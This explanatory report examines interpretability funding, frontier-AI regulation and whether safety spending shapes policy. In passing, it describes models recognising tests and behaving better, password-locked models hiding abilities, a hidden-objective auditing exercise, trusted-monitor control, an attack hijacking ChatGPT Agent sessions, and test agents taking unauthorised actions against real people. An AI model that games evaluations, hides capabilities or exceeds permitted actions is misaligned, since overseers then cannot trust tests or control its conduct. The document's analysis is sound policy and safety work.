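Venture capital is easier to track. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 (*Announcing Our $50M Series A*) and $150 million more in February 2026, in a round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. Ben's Bites' *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, quoting Bloomberg, gives the total raised as $209 million. An estimate of research spending should include only what the company spends on research. That excludes the $1.25 billion, which is what investors think the company is worth, and the part of the $209 million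 that will pay for sales, medical projects and software for customers.

Later in 2026 OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's staff were struggling that summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The money would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders and added nothing directly to research. OpenAI's interest suggests that companies will pay for interpretability when it might solve a problem of their own.

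Foundations fund interpretability research through general calls for safety research. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million across 21 topics and listed seven of them under model transparency. Interpretability's share of published work is similar to that share of topics, at about 35 per cent of the safety papers in Silva's count.

Governments began by funding work that was closer to explaining decisions than to interpretability. From 2017 to 2021, the US military's research agency, DARPA, spent roughly $70 million on a programme called Explainable AI, which aimed to produce systems whose reasons a soldier or an intelligence analyst could follow. Some teams made heat maps that highlighted the parts of a photograph that had most affected its classification. Others designed simpler models or studied how people use explanations.

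DARPA concluded in a 2021 retrospective that no single kind of explanation suits every user. People liked getting explanations, which helped most when the AI was wrong, but the effort of reading them could slow people down. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of image models and found that some popular kinds of heat map barely changed, so those maps couldn't have been explaining what the models had learned.

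DARPA has since funded related work, including AI Quantified, a programme that looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan said that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommended another programme, on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan did not say how much to spend on it, and the administration later asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by more than half.

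### An estimate for 2026

The total is an estimate based on assumptions because there are no published budgets. The table gives a low and a high figure, in millions of dollars, for each main source.

| Source | Low | High | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 30 | 120 | 50 people at $600,000 each, or 150 at $800,000 |
| Anthropic's compute | 24 | 360 | 2 per cent of $1.2 billion in safety compute, or 20 per cent of $1.8 billion |
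| Goodfire | 38 | 75 | $150 million spent over four years, or over two |
| Coefficient Giving | 45 | 158 | 10 or 35 per cent of $450 million in technical grants |
| Governments | 5 | 20 | A guess |
| Total | 142 | 733 | |

The staff numbers and the shares of compute are assumptions. The $450 million is 45 per cent of Coefficient's planned $1 billion, assuming technical research gets the same share as it did of the smaller total in 2025. Recipients will take several years to spend some of those grants. A third of the British-led Alignment Project's whole budget would be about $12 million, so the $20 million for governments leaves room for some American grants.

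Compute is the largest uncertainty and accounts for more than half of the difference between the two totals. Probes cost almost nothing to train, but training transcoders to imitate every layer of a frontier model can be very expensive. The table leaves out compute at OpenAI and Google, university salaries and smaller startups, so the true figure could exceed $733 million. Even $733 million would be less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic alone was spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate.

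### Does interpretability deserve more?

In April 2025, Amodei made the best-known case for spending more on interpretability. He argued that developers can't confidently rule out deception by watching a model's behaviour, because a deceptive model would behave well while being watched. Given recent progress, he thought researchers could probably develop something like an MRI scan for AI in five to ten years, which would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. But he expected AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, so interpretability might arrive too late unless people sped it up. He urged other labs to invest more, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

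Amodei pointed to an exercise in which one group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and other groups had to find it. Anthropic's paper on the exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), describes the flaw as a tendency to exploit errors in the system that scored the model's answers. Three of the four teams found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The result supports giving auditors deeper access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability itself, because the successful teams also searched the training data, and in a real audit they wouldn't know in advance that there was something to find.

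Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks interpretability drew talented people away from more useful safety work. His organisation did interpretability research before turning to AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. A control researcher might have a weaker, trusted model check everything a stronger one writes. Such measures don't require anyone to know what the stronger model is thinking, so Shlegeris believes they are more likely to be ready in time.

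Silva's count gives this argument some support, with 27 interpretability papers for every paper mainly about scheming and deception, biological risk, control or tests for dangerous abilities. The real imbalance is smaller, because the count leaves out company reports. The count also supports Shlegeris only if interpretability researchers would otherwise have worked on control. Some came from neuroscience or physics because they found neural networks fascinating, and without interpretability they might have left AI safety.

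Shlegeris accepts some uses of a model's internals. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, he and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt debated the question with Nanda. The sceptics advised looking for immediately useful applications, partly because a field is healthier when outsiders can judge its work by simple tests.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and doubts that the goal is achievable. It argues that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of a huge network, including the rare cases where danger is most likely. It adds that companies and institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into the field over about fifteen years without a lasting result. That last claim has been harder to defend since Google began using probes in Gemini. The point about rare cases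 is still strong, and the DeepMind test of autoencoders on unfamiliar prompts fits it well.

Potts was unconvinced by Cammarata, but he answered the sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He accepts that they may be right about particular techniques but thinks it is hard to deny that understanding models helps. He concludes from their criticism that researchers should prefer methods with a clear path from analysis to a better model.

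Nanda has moved a long way towards the sceptics and no longer expects deep and reliable knowledge of what AI systems are thinking. In December 2025, he and his Google DeepMind colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now choose a measurable task connected with a safety problem, try the simplest methods first, including reading the model's reasoning, and develop more complex ones only if those fail. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the post appeared, Nanda (2025) cited work by Anthropic in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested.

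With this approach, researchers would have found the weakness of autoencoders earlier, because they would have compared them with a plain probe at the start. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique from 2026, argues that if every method has to beat simpler alternatives on a task, the research that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Its example is a newer technique that translates activations into sentences. These sentences can describe thoughts the model never had, and nobody can trace which activations led to which words.

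Amodei and Nanda disagree more about whether to keep funding the more ambitious goal than about probes and steering. The case for reducing that funding was strongest at the end of 2025, after the autoencoder results. Cammarata's essay has reopened the question, which a fairly cheap experiment could test. Independent teams could label the neurons in an open model, use the labels to predict how it will answer unfamiliar prompts, and compare their predictions with those of people who have seen only its past answers. If the labels don't help, Shlegeris's complaint about talent will be much harder to answer.

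## Does weak understanding of AI decisions hold back regulation?

Poor understanding of AI models holds back one important kind of rule, a requirement that a company show a frontier model is safe before releasing it. It matters much less for decisions about individuals, such as loan refusals, because a lender can give the reasons the law asks for without looking inside the model. Many other AI rules are weak because legislators chose weak ones, or late because officials weren't ready.

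The argument that ignorance weakens regulation goes like this:

1. A rule works only if somebody can check whether a company has met its standard.
2. Checking some standards requires knowing why an AI system acts as it does.
3. Nobody has that knowledge yet.
4. Rules that set those standards will therefore be vague, late or unenforceable.

How much weak understanding of AI decisions holds back regulation depends on how many standards require that understanding. Fewer do than people who see it as an obstacle tend to assume.

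### Loan refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which puts the Equal Credit Opportunity Act into practice, requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant its principal reasons, at least on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, doesn't require a particular number of reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't just say the applicant's credit score was too low, but doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

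A lender can meet this standard with a model that nobody can interpret. Suppose an applicant scores 580 and needs 600. The lender reruns the application, changing one entry at a time to the average for people who only just passed. Changing debt adds 30 points and changing time at the same address adds 5, so the main reason is debt. If the lender uses the average for all applicants instead, changing debt adds 15 points and changing time at the same address adds 40, so the main reason is time at the address. Both answers are true, and the regulation's official commentary allows either comparison. A regulator with access to the model could check the notice by repeating the test.

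Opaque AI isn't why the standard is low. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, when lenders relied on loan officers and simple scorecards.

Reruns can miss a pattern that stands in for ethnicity unless somebody thinks to test for it. A regulator can still compare refusal rates for groups with similar repayment records, which may expose discrimination without identifying the pattern behind it. The model is harder to repair if that pattern is unknown.

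Opacity becomes a bigger problem if the bank uses a language model to read 30 pages of bank statements and write the refusal letter. The reason the model gives may not be what led to the refusal. The bank could look for the actual cause by changing details in the statements and rerunning the model, but there are thousands of details it could change.

According to *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the CFPB once required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In practice, a lender that couldn't identify its reasons couldn't lawfully use the model to refuse credit. The rule made lenders, rather than the regulator, responsible for understanding the models. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders using AI not to pick reasons from its sample checklist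 if those reasons didn't accurately describe the decision.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents on subjects such as medical debt and overdraft fees. The withdrawal followed a change of government, and credit models had not become harder to explain since 2022. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give applicants their reasons, but the agency's explicit warning that complexity is no excuse has been withdrawn.

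### The European right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act gives people a right that sounds stronger, to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must think those effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

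A rejected borrower probably can't use this right before 2 December 2027. Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025), but the EU has since amended the Act. The amended timetable, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. It does postpone until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems like credit scoring as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

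Some lenders may avoid the rules for longer. The amending law, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mostly exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. On a literal reading, a bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and does not change its design might never have to comply. Soares (2026) warned of this in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* while the law was still being negotiated.

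European borrowers already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may add little. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied the GDPR right to a customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a formula would not be enough, and suggested that the company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out by rerunning the application with different data. Article 86 could still help when a bank employee makes the final decision using an AI score, since the GDPR right mainly covers fully automated decisions.

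The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives other reasons for the delay. It cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervision, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their contact points for supervision, although states should have appointed their authorities by August 2025. The EU took only about nine months to turn the proposed changes into law.

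Weak understanding of how AI systems decide may have helped delay the standards, because it is hard to write a test for whether a system is accurate and robust enough when its failures are difficult to predict. But governments can appoint supervisors without interpretability research.

The amending law also makes it easier to look for bias without examining the model's inner workings. It lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. A bank could use such data to compare refusal rates between groups, but this provision does not require companies that merely use AI systems to do so.

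The EU's AI Office also gained the power to order operators of certain AI systems to provide access and explanations. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on companies that won't cooperate with an inspection. These powers should work well against a company that is hiding what it knows, but they won't help if the company has no explanation to give.

### What a clean safety test proves

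A frontier model's developer is often in that position. A bank's scoring model treats a test application like a real one, but a frontier model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Apollo Research discounted its own alignment tests of a Claude 4.6 model because of that possibility, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models were telling tests from real use more often.

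Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would carry out a cyberattack if it believed the request was real. A test catches nine in ten such models, and safe models always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 1.1 per cent. Now suppose dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches only 45 per cent of them, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to 5.8 per cent. If dangerous models always recognise the test, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

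A regulator can't easily tell which of these cases applies, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Understanding the model's internal process would help a great deal. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed activity linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The experiment provided evidence that the model's transcripts alone could not, though it couldn't show how the model would behave in every real situation.

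Test recognition is less of a problem when testers are measuring what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. They can train the model on successful examples, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and other researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability. A more capable model might hide an ability in ways that are harder to undo, and outside testers don't always have the access they need to retrain it.

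Weak understanding of AI decisions affects the risk thresholds in frontier labs' safety policies. A typical threshold requires stronger safeguards once a model can give serious help with biological weapons. This is easy to apply while models are clearly unable to give such help. Once they come close, the lab needs to know whether a poor score shows that the model lacks the ability. A bigger safety margin can only partly make up for not knowing.

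A lab or regulator can also reverse the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but applied them because it could no longer rule this out. A law could require safeguards unless a developer showed that they were unnecessary. Regulators could enforce such a law without progress in interpretability, but they would restrict some harmless models, and more of them as tests that found no danger became less convincing.

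### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

Regulators approve many medicines without knowing exactly how they work. Researchers still debate how paracetamol relieves pain, for example. Drug companies have to show in trials that a medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, but they don't have to explain how it works. This is a strong objection to the claim that regulation must wait for interpretability. It applies well to the bank's model, because the bank can test the model on old loans whose outcomes it knows, and most future applications will resemble those loans.

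The comparison with drugs fits frontier models less well. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, which a pill does not. Patients usually take a drug for a known condition at a known dose, while people use a general-purpose model for tasks that testers didn't anticipate. A lab may also replace its model within months, while a large drug trial can take years. However, drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, and AI regulators could collect reports of problems after a model's release.

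Aircraft manufacturers also rely heavily on testing. For example, they load a wing to at least 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service. But engineers understand why wings break, so they can use a few tests to predict how a wing will behave in conditions they haven't tested.

They need that knowledge because testing alone could never prove that an airliner is safe enough. Regulators expect catastrophic system failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below a given limit takes a failure-free test lasting roughly three divided by that limit. For an airliner, that is three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years.

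AI systems can go through test cases much faster, but rare failures are still easy to miss. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its AI agents' actions in August 2026. If the rate was the same in testing, a test of 10,000 actions would have an 81 per cent chance of including none that the monitor would block. A lab would need about 141,000 actions without a block to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below one in 47,000. A lab could run that many, but it is harder to make the tests resemble real work closely enough that the model behaves the same way.

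American officials certified the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding its new flight-control software, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing knew much more about the software than it had told them, so better disclosure could have helped. Disclosure may not be enough for a frontier AI model, because its developer may not know enough about how the model makes decisions.

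### Rules that don't depend on seeing inside a model

Many rules concern what a company does, so officials can check compliance without understanding its models. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An official can check whether a framework exists and whether a report arrived on time.

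However, a company chooses much of what goes into its framework, so it can comply by promising little. Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing the incident. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the damage is obvious, but a subtle weakness it adds to a program could go unnoticed for years. SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around controls. Those incidents are among the hardest to detect without good monitoring or some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

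Courts can also hold a developer liable without knowing why its model acted as it did, for example if an AI agent wipes a hospital's records. This gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. But liability does little about harms too large for the company to pay for, and victims may struggle to trace some harms to a model. If the law makes developers liable only for negligence, the court also has to decide which precautions were reasonable, which is difficult when experts don't know which ones work.

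How much weak understanding holds back licensing depends on what the licence requires. A regulator can check whether a company protects its model weights against theft or can shut a model down quickly. If a licence requires the model itself to be safe, the regulator has to rely on the same uncertain tests as the developer.

### The three American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

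| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirements | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Adam Schiff, a Senate Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards; developer liability for some unintended actions | Two House Democrats and one House Republican |

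A regulator could much more easily justify blocking a model after a bad test result than approving one after a good result. The MONITOR Act relies most on good results, because a regulator would have to approve every advanced model before release. The licence would offer little protection if the regulator accepted clean tests too readily, but the regulator might never approve anything if it demanded certainty.

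The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this difficulty by requiring less. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among its cosponsors. That version required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and its duties depended on the developer's size. An auditor can check much of this from a company's records. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

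The SAFE AI Act's safety standards would need good tests, but some of its other provisions would work without them. Evaluators inside a company could test models before staff began using them, and might see problems that don't appear in a public release. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the inputs to development. An inspector can measure an input such as compute without knowing why a model gave a particular answer, but growth in capabilities is harder to measure if the model can hide what it can do.

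Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. AI models are taking over AI research so quickly that rules written for today's systems could be out of date before they took effect. Some delay is hard to avoid because the government would have to hire evaluators and decide what they should measure.

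### Acting before the evidence is in

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting for more evidence. Rules based on limited evidence may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for conclusive evidence, a serious danger may arrive before they have prepared for it.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against waiting to regulate AI, and quote several people they disagree with. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep existing regulation until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Marginal risk is a useful test because restricting a chatbot may prevent very little if the bomb-making instructions it gives are ones anyone can find in a library. The computer scientists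 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the risk from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

The history of the EU's AI Act gives some support to people who would wait to regulate. The European Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and later postponed the duties for systems such as those used for credit scoring by 16 months.

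Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards harms that companies disclose and researchers can easily measure. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers can also find crude prejudice in a language model's output more easily than subtle associations. A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

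They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They set a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill beside 1965 testimony on smoking and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and the wording is very similar. The comparison shows that industries can use demands for evidence to delay regulation, but the demand may still be reasonable for AI. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, while in 2024 the case that AI could cause a catastrophe still rested mainly on theory.

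Casper and colleagues criticise one group of opponents for a conflict of interest. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for AI policy based on science. Five of them, including a vice-president at Meta, had business affiliations that the article didn't list. A note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The omission is a good reason to read the group's arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

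The two groups disagree less than it seems, and a duty to report incidents would suit both. Bommasani's group wanted strong evidence before "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for lighter ones. Casper's group wants governments to begin with rules that help people find and study risks, and lists 15 goals for such rules.

The cost of a rule should affect how much evidence it needs. Suppose a licensing system would cost $5 billion and prevent $20 billion of harm if a suspected danger were real. It would be worth having if the chance of the danger were above 25 per cent. A disclosure law that cost $100 million and prevented $5 billion of harm would be worth having if the chance were above 2 per cent. A government that rejects the disclosure law because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 2 per cent. If nobody knows the chance, as Narayanan and Kapoor could object, the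 government has no better evidence for that estimate than the law's supporters have for a higher one.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, partly because he wanted policy based on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that should produce some of that evidence.

Somebody would still have to judge the evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, a leading role in this. Researchers at the conference have the expertise, but Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023. Regulators might hesitate to rely on a consensus that the companies they regulate helped to form.

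### Ignorance and political will

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, including one that would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Bills about disclosure and audits did not pass more easily in 2026 than bills that require proof of safety, as they should have if weak understanding of AI decisions were the main obstacle to AI laws in Congress.

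The Senate was no faster. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence, none of which had a date for a vote. A regulator would not need to understand how a model reasons to test whether the company can switch it off. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

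By December the politics had shifted. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's existing approach to approving models into law. The security incidents of that summer are a likelier cause of this rapid change, since they made the danger more visible. No breakthrough in explaining AI decisions accounts for it, and the incidents did not make the models easier to understand. Congress is unlikely to pass any of the three proposals before its term ends in early January, so their supporters will probably have to start again in a House and Senate that Democrats will control.

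Legislators also choose how severe a law is. SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. California could have set a higher fine without knowing more about how neural networks work.

Ignorance and political will affect each other. In the 2024 letter, members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Such doubt makes it easier to vote against a bill, whether the legislator sincerely wants more evidence or just doesn't want regulation. But the missing evidence was about harm, and while better interpretability might have helped to show whether a model was inclined to do something dangerous, it couldn't have shown how many people would misuse it or how much damage they would do.

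Congress already knows enough to pass a disclosure law, fund inspectors and raise fines. If it passed the MONITOR Act, the regulator would still have to decide how far to trust a test that found no problems, because the model may have detected that it was being tested.

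## Does the money spent on safety change policy?

Safety spending sometimes changes policy, but the evidence is good only where a particular finding led to a particular response. In 2025, for example, OpenAI repaired a product within one business day of hearing from government testers. Philanthropists have paid for research, staff and campaigns that preceded policy changes, but it is usually hard to tell whether those changes would have happened anyway. Election spending, which people often confuse with research funding, has so far had the least effect on the law, although it has attracted the most attention.

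### Testers employed by the state

The testers in the OpenAI case worked for CAISI, the small American institute. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found that a skilled attacker could take over the session by combining them with a trick played on the AI. The combined attack worked about half the time.

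Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August of the same year and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to fix its products, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules. It also retrained some of its automatic filters.

This is the best evidence that safety spending changes anyone's conduct, because the company describes both what the testers found and what it changed. But both sides benefit from telling the story, and NIST cites the same repairs as a CAISI achievement. The testing was also voluntary, and a company that ignored its testers would be unlikely to write about it.

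The British institute has influenced its own government too. In April 2026 it tested Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and found it better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before. A week after Anthropic announced the model, two ministers cited the test in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They also cited the institute's estimate that capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, and asked companies to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting and get a basic security certificate. Six days later the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) cited both the test and the ministers' letter, told the operators to assess the risk and act on it, and said Ofcom would check their progress.

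The letters prove that officials used the finding, but not that they would have stayed silent without it, since Anthropic had already announced that the model had unusual abilities. The advice was not new either, since the ministers say they would recommend the same steps against ordinary hackers. Officials also disagreed about the size of the jump in the model's abilities, which the ministers called substantial and Ofcom called incremental. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the institute had stressed the limits of its test and that the security expert Bruce Schneier warned against overstating the immediate threat.

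The institute later had to change how it runs its own tests. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had given the agents internet access because the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and had been too slow to revisit that judgement. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it works. OpenAI, one of whose models was involved, promised clearer procedures for reporting such incidents.

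### Research that supplies standards and thresholds

The idea of a capability threshold, at which a company must add safeguards, came partly from a nonprofit. In September 2023 ARC Evals, which later became METR, proposed that labs publish policies stating which dangerous abilities would trigger which precautions. Anthropic published the first such policy that month and thanked the group for its help. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish a framework, including how they define and assess their thresholds.

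METR is funded by donations, so philanthropic money helped to pay for an idea that became law in California just over two years after ARC Evals proposed it. The idea's path into law is easy to trace, but it is less certain that the idea depended on the money. Anthropic was already working on its own policy, and another group might have proposed something similar. By the time California legislated, the largest companies had already agreed to publish frameworks, so the law mostly made an existing promise enforceable.

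### Fellowships and think tanks

Funding can also affect policy by supporting the people who help draft it. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a large American think tank, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests.

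This is good evidence that people at a grant-funded institution helped to write policy, but weaker evidence that the grants changed the policy, because the White House could have got similar advice from other experts. The effect also didn't last, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Fellowships affect policy more slowly. 80,000 Hours says many of the people who staffed governments' AI safety institutes gained their experience through fellowships or research programmes that relied on grants. It also says a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The think tank had already considered this, and the grant led it to go ahead. The fellowship therefore probably exists because of the grant, but 80,000 Hours doesn't trace any law or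 decision to a fellow. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the matter, because Coefficient is its main funder.

### The campaign against a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. If it had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53.

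80,000 Hours counts the campaign against the ban among the most influential work in AI safety and says it relied on philanthropic support. But the campaign also had powerful allies who didn't need that money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. When she abandoned a compromise the night before the vote, the ban could no longer pass, and even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. The lopsided result therefore overstates senators' opposition to the ban.

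Grant-funded groups may have helped to assemble that opposition, and a small contribution can decide a close negotiation, but nobody has shown that theirs did. The victory was incomplete, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Money in the 2026 elections

A month after the Senate vote, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its plan to punish legislators who pushed state rules. The network had more than $100 million in backing. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz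 gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

By October 2026 the network was in trouble. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that its latest filing showed no new donations in the third quarter. The network had spent only $28.4 million, and a spokesman for Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted giving. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Axios) that Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

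Groups that favour safety rules were growing at the same time. The largest, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic. Guardrails Alliance, backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million, and a newer group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of spending. Some donors told Axios they had given money because they feared industry money would frighten candidates into silence.

Election spending totals differ because they count different things. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses federal filings for spending on races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes a separate tracker. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts what AI companies and their leaders gave, including Anthropic's money for the safety side.

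| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gage | $27.9m for the industry side, $44.4m for the safety side | Super PACs' spending on races to 6 November; the safety side includes populist groups |
| Curi | $48m | Spending by safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October |
| Stan | $79m | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate seats |
| Campaign Legal Center | over $180m | Gifts to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, on both sides |

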